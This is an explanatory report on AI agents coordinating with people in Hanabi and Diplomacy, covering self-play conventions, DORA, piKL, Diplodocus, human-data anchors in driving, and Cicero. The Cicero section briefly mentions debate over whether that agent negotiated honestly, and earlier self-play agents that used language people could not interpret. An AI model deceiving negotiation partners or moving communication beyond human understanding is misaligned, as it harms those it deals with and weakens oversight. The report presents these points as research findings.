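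A pair can have a larger gap and still play worse. The human pairs' gap was 4.5 points larger than Level 5's, but they averaged 18.52 points, compared with 24.16 for Level 5 with its own copy. Human players can make mistakes unrelated to conventions, such as forgetting a hint, while the agents were trained to score as high as possible with copies of themselves.

A large gap also doesn't show how much a convention is worth. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by only 2 points, because the agents played many of the same cards a turn later. When they stopped the agents from ever playing a card based on colour hints alone, the score fell by 5.8 points.

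Conventions can also do harm with the wrong partner. Level 5 failed no more than 1 percent of the time after a colour hint from its own copy, but 13.3 percent of the time after one from level 1, which does not use colour hints to tell its partner to play. Level 5 misread level 1 much as people had misread Outer. The pair averaged 19.33 points, fewer than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with its own copy.

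### Conventions that people are taught

The hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system called the H-Group conventions, which includes the finesse. The AH2AC2 paper describes the system as a collection of techniques that players learn and combine according to their skill, so two people who both use it may still play differently.

People who know the system can use it from the first turn. In the opening turns, the gap was +18.3 points for humans and +6.8 for level 5, but the two gaps were nearly equal in the middle of the game.

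Fukushima and Puphal found almost the same pattern of gaps in the games that the AH2AC2 designers released, with an overall gap of +27.6 points. Those games come from the same website, so the pattern is typical of that community, not of everyone who plays Hanabi. Fukushima and colleagues expect casual players to rely less on conventions. People from a board game club, or participants who have just learned the rules, may not know the finesse. An agent that plays well with the AH2AC2 proxies could puzzle them, and an agent that suits them might disappoint an expert.

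Fukushima and Puphal found that clones trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the ones that only people use. A test partner built from a clone could therefore lack the conventions that are hardest for an agent to learn. This could apply to the AH2AC2 proxies, which begin as clones, though their further training may change it.

Because the H-Group conventions are written down, an agent can also learn them without playing or watching a game. AH2AC2 tested this by describing the conventions to DeepSeek-R1. Its average score with the two-player proxies rose from 5.43 to 9.91 points, but it still lost all its lives in at least half of the games. With three players, the description made almost no difference.

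## Why does self-play fail in seven-player Diplomacy?

Hanabi partners share every point, whereas only one of the seven players in the board game Diplomacy can win. Self-play still has trouble with conventions in Diplomacy because players can hardly make progress without help from their rivals. DORA, an agent trained only by self-play, beat top human players in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it scored less than an even share against six copies of a strong agent built on human play. Two separately trained DORA agents also did badly with each other.

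### Seven powers and 34 supply centres

Each player leads a great power in Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A power starts with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets. Every game year has a spring and a fall round of movement. After the fall round, a power takes over any centre its units occupy, then adds or removes units to match its number of centres. A power that controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, the remaining players can agree to a draw.

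In each round, the players secretly write an order for every unit they control and then reveal all the orders together. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. All units are equally strong. According to the rulebook from Renegade Game Studios, the only element of chance is which country each player gets.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) illustrates how support works. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to do the same. The two are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille, that army can no longer give support, and neither side gets in.

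Players can also support other powers' units. If Germany ordered its army in Munich to support France's move from Paris to Burgundy, France would not need support from Marseille. The support must match the move exactly, so it would be wasted if France sent the Paris army to Picardy instead.

Researchers commonly use sum-of-squares scoring for draws. A power with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all the powers' squared centre counts. If one power wins outright, it scores 1 and the others score 0. The scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players average 1/7 each, or about 14.3 percent.

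Two players can still gain together at a third's expense. Suppose France and Germany have 12 centres each and England has 10. A draw would give them 37, 37 and 26 percent of the score. If France and Germany help each other take two centres apiece from England, a draw would give them 46 percent each and England 8 percent. But if France then takes four centres from Germany, it reaches 18 and wins, and Germany gets nothing. So a player who gives support may be strengthening a future attacker. According to the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, a player needs others' help to survive but must eventually stand alone to win.

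In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before writing their orders. The no-press version bans talk, so they can communicate only through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) lists some of the signals people use. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or propose a draw by ordering units to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. The Switzerland signal is a convention, since another impossible order would have worked as well.

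### Self-play that began with human games

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. They then trained a copy further by self-play for about 20,000 updates. In a tournament that mixed many agents, the two versions had similar skill ratings, 28.1 for the imitator and 27.4 for the self-play agent.

The self-play agent won more often in direct comparisons but cooperated less effectively. One self-play agent playing against six imitators won 14.0 percent of games outright, while one imitator playing against six self-play agents won 6.2 percent. Paquette and colleagues also measured the share of supports for another power that decided whether an attack or defence succeeded. This share was 10.2 percent for the imitator and 5.3 percent after self-play, although the self-play agent supported other powers more often. In human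 games, it was 7.7 percent without messages and 23.6 percent with private messages.

Anthony and colleagues also began with an imitation of human play, but kept human-like moves available during training. In each position, their program sampled possible sets of orders, half of them from the original imitator. It estimated how well each set would do against sampled orders from the other players and chose the best. It then trained the networks on the resulting games.

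One self-play agent scored 19.4 percent on average among six copies of DipNet, above the even share of about 14.3 percent. A single DipNet among six copies of that agent scored 0.8 percent. So self-play can make an agent stronger among human-like players, at least when its training stays close to human moves. The self-play agents still attacked their neighbours more often than the imitator did, and gave much less support to other powers' defending units.

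### How DORA learns without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed the human games altogether. Their agent, DORA, starts with two untrained networks. One proposes orders for each power, and the other estimates how much each power will eventually score from a given position. DORA then plays against its own copies, and in each position the program does the following:

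1. It samples sets of orders for each power from the first network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It can't consider them all, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal sets.
2. It computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn only. To do this, it simulates the turn 256 times, and each power gradually shifts towards the orders that would have done better against the others' choices. The second network supplies the value of the position that each combination of orders leads to.
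3. It looks for good orders that the first network missed. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, tests the new versions against the equilibrium, and adds the best one if it is a clear improvement. Then it computes the equilibrium again.
4. It draws each power's orders from the equilibrium, with an occasional random choice among the candidates, and moves to the next position.

The equilibrium then trains both networks. The first learns to propose the orders that the equilibrium uses. The second learns to predict

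r(s) + γ Σ over a of σ(a) · V(f(s, a))

Here s is the position, r(s) is any score received there, and σ(a) is the probability the equilibrium gives to the combination of orders a. These orders lead to the position f(s, a), V is the network's estimate of a position's value, and γ is the discount on later scores. The procedure uses no human moves.

Step 3 matters because a position can have very few good replies. In one game, Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, but only two would have driven out a French army that threatened its centres.

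### Two players

France vs Austria is a popular two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. Bakhtin and colleagues invited five top players of this version, ranked between 1st and 29th on webdiplomacy.net, to practise against DORA as much as they liked and then play games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent in 13 games as France, which is the harder side. Its overall average was 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

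DORA had not found an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to exploit DORA's weaknesses, and it won 90.5 percent of its games against DORA. But people did not find enough of these weaknesses to win.

### One newcomer among six copies

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates people. SearchBot starts with a similar imitation and computes an equilibrium one turn ahead. The third, here called the human-start agent, uses nearly the same training as DORA, without step 3, but its networks first learned from human games. The network that proposes orders stayed fixed during this agent's training games, so the candidate orders remained human-like.

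In each test, one agent joined six copies of another. The table shows the newcomer's average score in percent, and an even share is 14.3:

| Newcomer | Among six DipNet | Among six SearchBot | Among six DORA | Among six human-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-start | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

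Six copies of DORA easily beat every other agent that took the seventh seat. When a single DORA played six copies of DipNet, it scored more than an even share (one-seventh), but less than half of what SearchBot scored in the same position. Against six copies of SearchBot, DORA scored less than an even share, while the agent that started from human data scored more than twice an even share.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA agent that differed only in its random start. One agent scored 7.5 percent against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 percent against six copies of the first. If both had learned the same conventions, each would have averaged about 14.3 percent.

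### Why one algorithm gives both results

In the two-player version, playing any equilibrium is enough. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an idealized version of DORA's training, which considers every legal order, converges to one. That guarantee does not hold with seven players, where some can gain by cooperating against others.

Suppose Italy and Austria both want to drive Turkey out of a province that either could attack. One must attack while the other supports. If both attack, their units block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. "Italy attacks" and "Austria attacks" are both stable arrangements, like driving on the left or the right. If the copies in self-play have settled on one arrangement, an outsider that expects the other will fail to match its ally's orders.

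Training also reinforces whatever the agents settle on. If an order that people like does slightly worse among the copies, the first network proposes it less often, until it drops out of the 50 candidates and the agent stops preparing for players who might choose it. The second network learns what positions are worth when all seven powers play in the agent's own style. Play can therefore drift away from human habits without lowering the agent's score against copies of itself.

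The human-start agent shows this drift. These are its average scores as a newcomer among six SearchBots after different amounts of training:

| Proposals during training | 50,000 updates | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the human imitation | 36.3 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| Updated by self-play | – | 20.5 | 18.6 |

A similar agent without self-play training scored 13.9 percent, so a limited amount of self-play helped a great deal. Further self-play reduced the gain, and reduced it more when the network that proposes orders was free to change. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by fixing that network and stopping self-play early.

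Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) compared agents' moves with those in about 630 human games and found that self-play agents drifted away from human play as training continued, even if they had started from an imitation of it. Part of the difference comes from the equilibrium computation itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard algorithms for computing equilibria, including the one DORA uses, predict expert human moves in Diplomacy poorly.

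### Is DORA simply weak?

A simpler explanation for DORA's low scores is that it plays badly. Seven-player games are four to five times longer than two-player ones and each equilibrium takes more computation, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network. The training may also have missed many good moves. One agent trained from scratch without step 3 scored 3.5 percent against six SearchBots after 300,000 updates, and 8.0 percent after 60,000 more updates with step 3.

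Human experts also thought DORA was weak. For the 2022 paper, three experienced players each reviewed seven of DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them, and all three criticized its play. One noted easily avoidable blunders even when DORA was working alone, which a difference in conventions does not explain. Another thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. The same reviewer added that DORA did not allow for players who want revenge.

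The results with six copies of DORA do not prove that it is strong. Anthony and colleagues point out that a group of agents could follow a fixed set of moves and unite against anyone who departs from it. Every newcomer would then lose, even if the group played poorly otherwise.

But weakness alone cannot explain both directions of the test. If one agent were better than another, it should get more than an even share as the newcomer, and the weaker agent should get less. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern, since SearchBot scores 49.4 percent among copies of DipNet and DipNet scores 0.8 percent among copies of SearchBot. DORA and the human-start agent do not, because each scores about 2 or 3 percent among copies of the other. The two DORA agents don't fit it either, even though they had the same training and network. Their result is the best evidence for incompatible conventions, although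 it comes from only two runs.

DORA therefore seems both weaker than the best agents and incompatible with them. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained three of the self-play agents with identical network designs and tested them in a varied pool of human-like agents. DORA's average score was 13 percent, the same as in a later tournament with people. An agent that started from human games averaged 15 percent, and one whose proposals also stayed fixed during training averaged 20 percent.

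## How does human-regularized planning work?

Human-regularized planning penalizes an agent for playing differently from people. The agent still looks for moves that raise its score, but it chooses a move people rarely make only if that move is clearly better. Jacob and colleagues built this penalty into a planning method called piKL, and in 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues combined it with self-play. Their two agents, both named Diplodocus, had average scores of 27 and 26 percent in no-press Diplomacy games with people, where an even share is about 14 percent. DORA averaged 13 percent. The method needs records of human games, and its agents pick up the habits of the people in those records.

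### The penalty

piKL starts with a network that imitates human games. This imitation is the anchor policy τ, and it stays fixed. Each player then looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's average reward against the other players' policies, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

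KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ over a of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability of choosing an action to τ's, averaged over the actions that π chooses. It is zero if the two policies are the same, small if π only shifts probability among actions that people often choose, and large if π relies on actions that people rarely choose. If recorded drivers keep left 80 percent of the time, always keeping left has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, and always keeping right has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

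Let Q(a) be the average reward of action a against the other players. The best policy under the penalty is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be scaled to add up to 1. The policy starts from the human probabilities and raises the probabilities of actions that lead to high rewards.

In Diplomacy, an outright win is worth 1. If people choose one set of orders 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, the rare orders must be worth λ · log 90, or about 4.5λ, more than the common ones for the agent to choose both equally often. That difference is 0.45, nearly half a win, at λ = 0.1, but only 0.0045 at λ = 0.001.

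### Planning a turn of Diplomacy

Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too. The program therefore works out everyone's policy together, much as DORA does. The imitation network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each power, and the program simulates the turn several hundred times, using a second network to value the resulting positions. Q(a) is the average reward that an action would have earned against the others' orders in the simulations so far. After each simulation, every power changes its policy to

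π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a))/(κ + λ))

κ is a temperature that falls towards zero. At first, Q(a) is based on only a few simulations, and a high κ keeps the probabilities close to even. When κ reaches zero, the formula becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). When λ = 0 and κ is above zero, the formula reduces to an older algorithm called hedge, which does not account for how people play.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the average of the policies computed in this way has a divergence from the anchor of at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. In the driving game D is 1, so a driver with λ = 1 cannot end up always keeping right, because that policy has a divergence of 1.61. They also prove that in a two-player zero-sum game the average policies are close to an equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can gain more than λ · log(1/τ) by changing alone, where τ is the probability of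 the action that people choose least. If τ is 1/1,000 and λ is 0.001, the limit is about 0.007.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL reduces to quantal response equilibrium, a model from economics in which imperfect players choose worse actions with exponentially lower probability.

### The driving game with a human anchor

Without an anchor, "both left" and "both right" are equally good, and self-play may settle on either. Now suppose that two players share an anchor that keeps left 80 percent of the time, and that both use the same λ. Let p be the probability that each keeps left. Keeping left then earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. The piKL formula gives

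p/(1 − p) = (0.8/0.2) · exp((2p − 1)/λ)

Taking logarithms and writing logit p for log(p/(1 − p)), this becomes

logit p = logit 0.8 + (2p − 1)/λ

A value of p that solves the equation is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The table shows how often a driver who follows each solution matches a copy of itself, and how often it matches a person who keeps left 80 percent of the time:

| λ | Solution p | Matches with a copy | Matches with a person |
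|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 0.80 | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 82% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 93% | 22% |

At λ = 1, the only solution is for both drivers to favor the side of the road that humans favor. The penalty also makes the drivers somewhat indecisive, because each keeps some of the randomness in human play. Lowering λ removes most of that randomness, and at λ = 0.2 the drivers almost always keep left.

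However, at λ = 0.2 there is also a second solution, in which both copies usually keep right, the wrong side. If the partner nearly always keeps right, the reward for matching outweighs the penalty for leaving the anchor. The two copies match each other 93 percent of the time, so the problem is hard to see from their own score, but they match a person only 22 percent of the time.

The equation also has a third solution near 0.25, which is a dividing point. Two players who repeatedly adjust to each other move to the left side if they start above the dividing point and to the right side if they start below it. Without an anchor, the dividing point would be 0.5. A weak anchor therefore makes the wrong convention harder to reach but does not rule it out.

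A strong enough anchor leaves the equation with only one solution. The slope of logit p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4. The right-hand side has a constant slope of 2/λ, which is at most 4 when λ is 0.5 or more. The two sides can then be equal at only one value of p, whatever probabilities the anchor assigns. With an 80 percent anchor, the wrong-side solution disappears at a lower λ, about 0.225.

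The anchor can select a convention only if people have one. If recorded drivers split evenly between the two sides of the road, the only solution for λ ≥ 0.5 is p = 0.5, where each driver picks a side at random. When λ is below 0.5, driving on the left and driving on the right both become solutions again, as in self-play.

These thresholds depend on the size of the rewards. In the driving game, one choice determines the whole payoff. A single turn in Diplomacy usually changes a player's expected score much less, so a λ of 0.1 keeps an agent close to the human imitation policy.

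### How well piKL predicts human moves

The planner assumes that the other players follow the policies it computes for them, so those policies should resemble what people do. Jacob and colleagues tested this on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy by measuring how often a method's most probable order for a unit matched the player's. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network did. At λ = 0.001, it was about 6 percentage points more accurate than planning without a penalty. Agents trained by self-play did much worse. DORA predicted 29.1 percent of orders, and the agent that started from human games and kept its proposals fixed predicted 37.8 percent.

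They also had one piKL agent play six copies of the imitation network. These are its average scores in percent, with a standard error of about 1.7 points:

| λ | 0 (hedge) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.5 | 46.9 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 21.1 |

A small penalty improved the agent's own score, with the best setting beating planning without a penalty by about 6 points, or 2.6 standard errors. This is probably because planning without one assumes that neighbours will find moves that human-like players do not make. With a large penalty the agent lost most of its score, though even at λ = 0.1 it got well over an even share.

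The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, several of which plan without human regularization. There, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for an agent with the same networks but no penalty.

Hanabi shows more clearly what the penalty keeps and what it lets go. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on 235,954 games from Board Game Arena. Their planner estimates the value of each legal move by simulating how the game would continue, then applies the piKL formula. The table shows how often each method predicted the human move, and the average score when two copies played each other:

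| Method | Human moves predicted | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| piKL, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| piKL, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.81 |

λ is larger than in Diplomacy because a Hanabi game is worth up to 25 points. At λ = 2, the agent was about one percentage point less accurate than the imitation policy but scored 12.8 points more.

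The formula explains how both can happen. A team that loses its last life loses its whole score, so the difference in Q is large and outweighs the human probabilities. Two ways of signalling the same card differ little in Q, so the human probabilities determine which one is chosen. In Jacob and colleagues' games, the planner avoided many of the imitator's blunders and kept the imitator's signalling conventions. They did not test the planner with people, and these scores come from copies playing together.

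In chess and Go, planning close to human play also improved predictions of human moves. Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that approximately optimizes a similar penalized objective. It raised accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent on games between chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent on professional Go games. With the same settings, it won about 88 percent of games against the imitation network in both chess and Go. The accuracy gain in chess was larger when players had more time, which fits the idea that people plan as well as follow habit. Strong Go programs that learned without human games predicted only 35 to 43 percent of professional moves.

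### Players with different values of λ

People balance habit and calculation differently, and one person's balance may change from turn to turn. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values, in a method called DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"). In each round of planning, every power draws a λ and chooses its orders from the policy for that value. Each λ represents a type of player, and types with a higher λ follow human habits more closely and pursue reward less. Every type plans against the whole mixture of types.

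Mixing players with different values of λ can rule out the wrong convention even when some of them would accept it. Suppose half of the drivers have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.2. If all the λ = 0.2 drivers moved to the right, the λ = 1 drivers would still keep left about three times in four. About 38 percent of all drivers would then keep left, which is above the dividing point of 25 percent, so the λ = 0.2 drivers would drift back. In the only remaining solution, the λ = 1 drivers keep left 91 percent of the time and the λ = 0.2 drivers 99.7 percent.

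The agent also has to choose a λ for itself. The other players don't know that one of them is a program, so it makes sense to model them as a human-like mixture. The agent has no reason to copy their mistakes, so it plays a low λ. Separating the two choices shows how several approaches are related:

| Approach | λ assumed for other players | λ the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | High | High |
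| Best response to a clone | Very high | Low |
| Equilibrium without human data | Low | Low |
| Diplodocus | A mixture of high and low | Low |

A clone, which is a pure imitation network, sometimes makes terrible moves that few people would make, and an agent trained as a best response to it can learn to rely on them. The low-λ types in the mixture correct this because they avoid serious mistakes, and the high-λ types keep the model near human conventions.

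### Training Diplodocus

Planning one turn ahead is only as good as the network that judges the resulting positions. Human games alone give a rough estimate, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained the networks further by self-play. They kept most of DORA's training loop and made these changes:

- The networks start as imitations of about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net instead of from random weights. For these, Bakhtin and colleagues used only moves by the top half of rated players, and dropped turns in which a player had run out of time.
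- DiL-piKL computes the policies in each position, and its penalty always refers to the original imitation. Self-play can change the network that proposes orders, but it cannot move the anchor.
- In the training games, each power plays a λ drawn at random from the distribution. The proposal network learns from random values of λ as well, so it suggests both typical human orders and stronger ones.

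This training also teaches the second network what positions are worth when capable, human-like players continue the game. Diplomacy has defensive lines that hold only if the defender gives accurate orders every turn. If a clone that blunders plays the rest of the game, such a line looks much weaker than it is.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with players at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with players at 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to training, because in the test games both versions assumed that the others' λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and both played 0.0001 themselves. On the opening turn they used higher values, playing 0.01 themselves, to get more varied and more human-like openings.

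### Scores against other programs

To compare agents, Bakhtin and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight baseline agents and the one under test, and played 1,000 games per agent. Each average has a standard error of 1 point:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Self-play from human games, proposals fixed | 20% |
| Best response to a clone | 18% |
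| Self-play from human games | 15% |
| Planning without a penalty, on imitation networks | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |

All seven agents have the same network design, so differences in size do not explain the gap. But the pool suits Diplodocus, because five of the eight members also plan with DiL-piKL and so behave much like the players that Diplodocus trained with.

To test whether planning with DiL-piKL during the game could provide part of the advantage without any special training, Bakhtin and colleagues changed only the planning method. DiL-piKL scored about the same as hedge with networks trained only by imitation, but much higher than hedge with networks trained by self-play under DiL-piKL. The agent evidently needs the penalty during both training and play.

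The penalty also stopped the drift away from human play that self-play had caused. During training, Diplodocus-High improved against six copies of a human-like planner and still predicted human moves well. DORA and the self-play agent that started from human games scored far lower against the same planner.

### The tournament with 62 people

The stronger test was a tournament of 200 no-press games. Each game had one agent and six people, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The people knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. They came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net and ranged from beginners to experts. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude.

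Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games, 39 of them people. The ranking uses Elo, a rating that also takes into account the strength of the opponents and the starting country. France turned out to be the best start and England the worst. These are some of the results, with one standard error:

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
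| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Person with the most games | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| Best response to a clone | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Diplodocus-High scored about three standard errors above an even share, so it clearly did well among these players. It also scored 14 points more than DORA, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

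The other comparisons are much less certain. Diplodocus-High led the best response to a clone by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is 5 to 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than the best response to a clone. They conclude that it plays at least at the level of experts in this group. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but the one with 35 percent played only two games and the one with 29 percent played only one. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, until Bakhtin and colleagues noticed.

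The evidence for modelling a mixture of players therefore comes mainly from the games between programs, where Diplodocus led the best response to a clone by at least 10 points. The tournament results also support this approach, but 50 games per agent were too few to be conclusive.

### What expert players thought

The three experienced players who criticized DORA also reviewed the other agents' games, again without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, as the most human-like and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

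The reviewers agreed less about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another thought it very weak and said it abandoned its own position for doubtful adventures. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, and another as very strong. Each had seen different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Their criticisms suggest that the method still has shortcomings. One reviewer said Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Another said Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned an understanding it had just built. The agents plan only one turn ahead, and nothing in the calculation commits them to an ally for longer.

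The best response to a clone had a different weakness. It offered support to every power, and one reviewer said that signalling friendship to all of them was the same as signalling nothing. Another saw it support players who were moving into its own supply centres. Training may have encouraged this, because a clone responds to support roughly as the recorded players did, and those players had mostly received support from others who meant it.

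### How much human data the anchor needs

The 46,000 games used to train Diplodocus exist because Diplomacy has an active online community. Many tasks have no such archive, so the method's usefulness depends partly on how little data it can work with.

A study of simulated driving suggests that it can be very little. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars by self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They added a penalty for departing from an anchor that imitated human drivers, and varied how much recorded driving the anchor had learned from. In the tests, one car drove among recorded human traffic in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes:

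| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

In the last column, any collision counts as a failure, including those that were not the car's fault. Thirty minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data brought no further reduction. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes. At-fault collisions were also milder with an anchor, with 2 percent involving a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent in self-play. Cars with an anchor drove more slowly and kept more distance, but they left the road more often, so 30 minutes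 of data did not improve the overall success rate.

A small sample can be enough because the cars already learn to drive from the reward, so the human data only has to show which of many workable styles people use. In the driving game, if 80 percent of people keep left, the chance that most drivers in a random sample of 15 keep right is less than 1 in 200.

The recorded traffic in these tests cannot react, so the study does not show how people would respond to the cars. Collisions were more common in the 200 hardest scenes, at 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not yet know how much the result depends on the quality of the anchor.

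Hanabi needs more data, probably because it has more conventions, some of them rare. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* used imitation followed by penalized self-play to build strong human proxies from about 100,000 games. When the same method was given only the 1,858 released two-player games, it played much worse with those proxies than off-belief learning did, even though off-belief learning uses no human games. An anchor built from a small sample can therefore give worse results than using no anchor.

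### Whose habits the anchor copies

An anchor represents only the people whose games were recorded. The released two-player games from hanab.live, the site that supplied the data for the Hanabi proxies, average 23.37 points, while the Board Game Arena games that Jacob and colleagues used for training average 15.88. An anchor trained on either site's games would count as a model of human play, but the two groups play at different levels and probably expect different things from a hint.

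The Diplomacy tournament could not reveal this kind of mismatch. Many of its players came from the website that supplied the games used to train the anchor, so Diplodocus played against people whose habits it had learned. We don't know how it would do with a group that signals differently.

The planner corrects a human habit only if a much better option is among the 30 candidates it compares. A set of orders that the proposal network almost never suggests will not be among them, however good it is.

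The same holds for a convention learned from the wrong group. The driver with λ = 1 who learned from people keeping left 80 percent of the time keeps left 90 percent of the time. In a country where people keep right 80 percent of the time, that driver would match them only 26 percent of the time, about half as often as someone who tossed a coin.

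## What did Cicero show about playing with people?

Cicero is an agent from Meta that plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before writing their orders. It combines human-regularized planning with a language model and negotiates in English. In 40 league games in 2022, it averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with an even share of about 14 percent. In a later study, Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but people persuaded each other about twice as often as it persuaded them. Its moves therefore seem to explain more of its success than its messages do, although nobody has yet tested a version that sends no messages with people. Researchers also disagree about whether it played honestly.

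### Why self-play cannot supply the language

Private messages leave much more room for private codes than orders do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which self-play agents did well at a task while using language that people could not interpret. A varied pool of training partners helped in Overcooked but would not fix this, because almost any word could stand for almost any meaning and no pool can cover all the possible languages.

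An agent that imitates human messages has the opposite weakness, because it writes normal English but negotiates no better than the people it copies. Cicero therefore uses a planner to decide which orders to propose and a language model trained on human games to put them into words.

### A language model that writes from a plan

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After general training on internet text, it learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. It predicts a player's next message from the board, the recent orders and all of that player's conversations. It also receives an intent, a list of the orders that the sender and the recipient are expected to give. For example, when writing to France as England, the model asks for support if the intent has France helping an English army into Belgium, and offers support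 if the intent has England helping France into Belgium.

The recorded games contain messages and final orders, but not what each sender intended when writing a message. Final orders are a poor guide to intent, because a sender may have lied or changed plans later. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second model to predict the orders that two players would give if their conversation stopped at a given message. They left out the 5 percent of turns in which a player had most likely lied, based on how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next turn. They also added to each conversation a line in which both players confirm that they have entered their orders. On a small test set, the predicted intents matched the orders mentioned in the message 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

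Two Diplomacy experts from the team then rated messages for 126 positions, without knowing which version of the model had written them:

| What the language model received | Fits the position | Fits the plan | Notably good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

### One exchange, from prediction to reply

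In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays Italy. Austria writes that both countries could grow quickly if Italy supported Austria's move into Bohemia.

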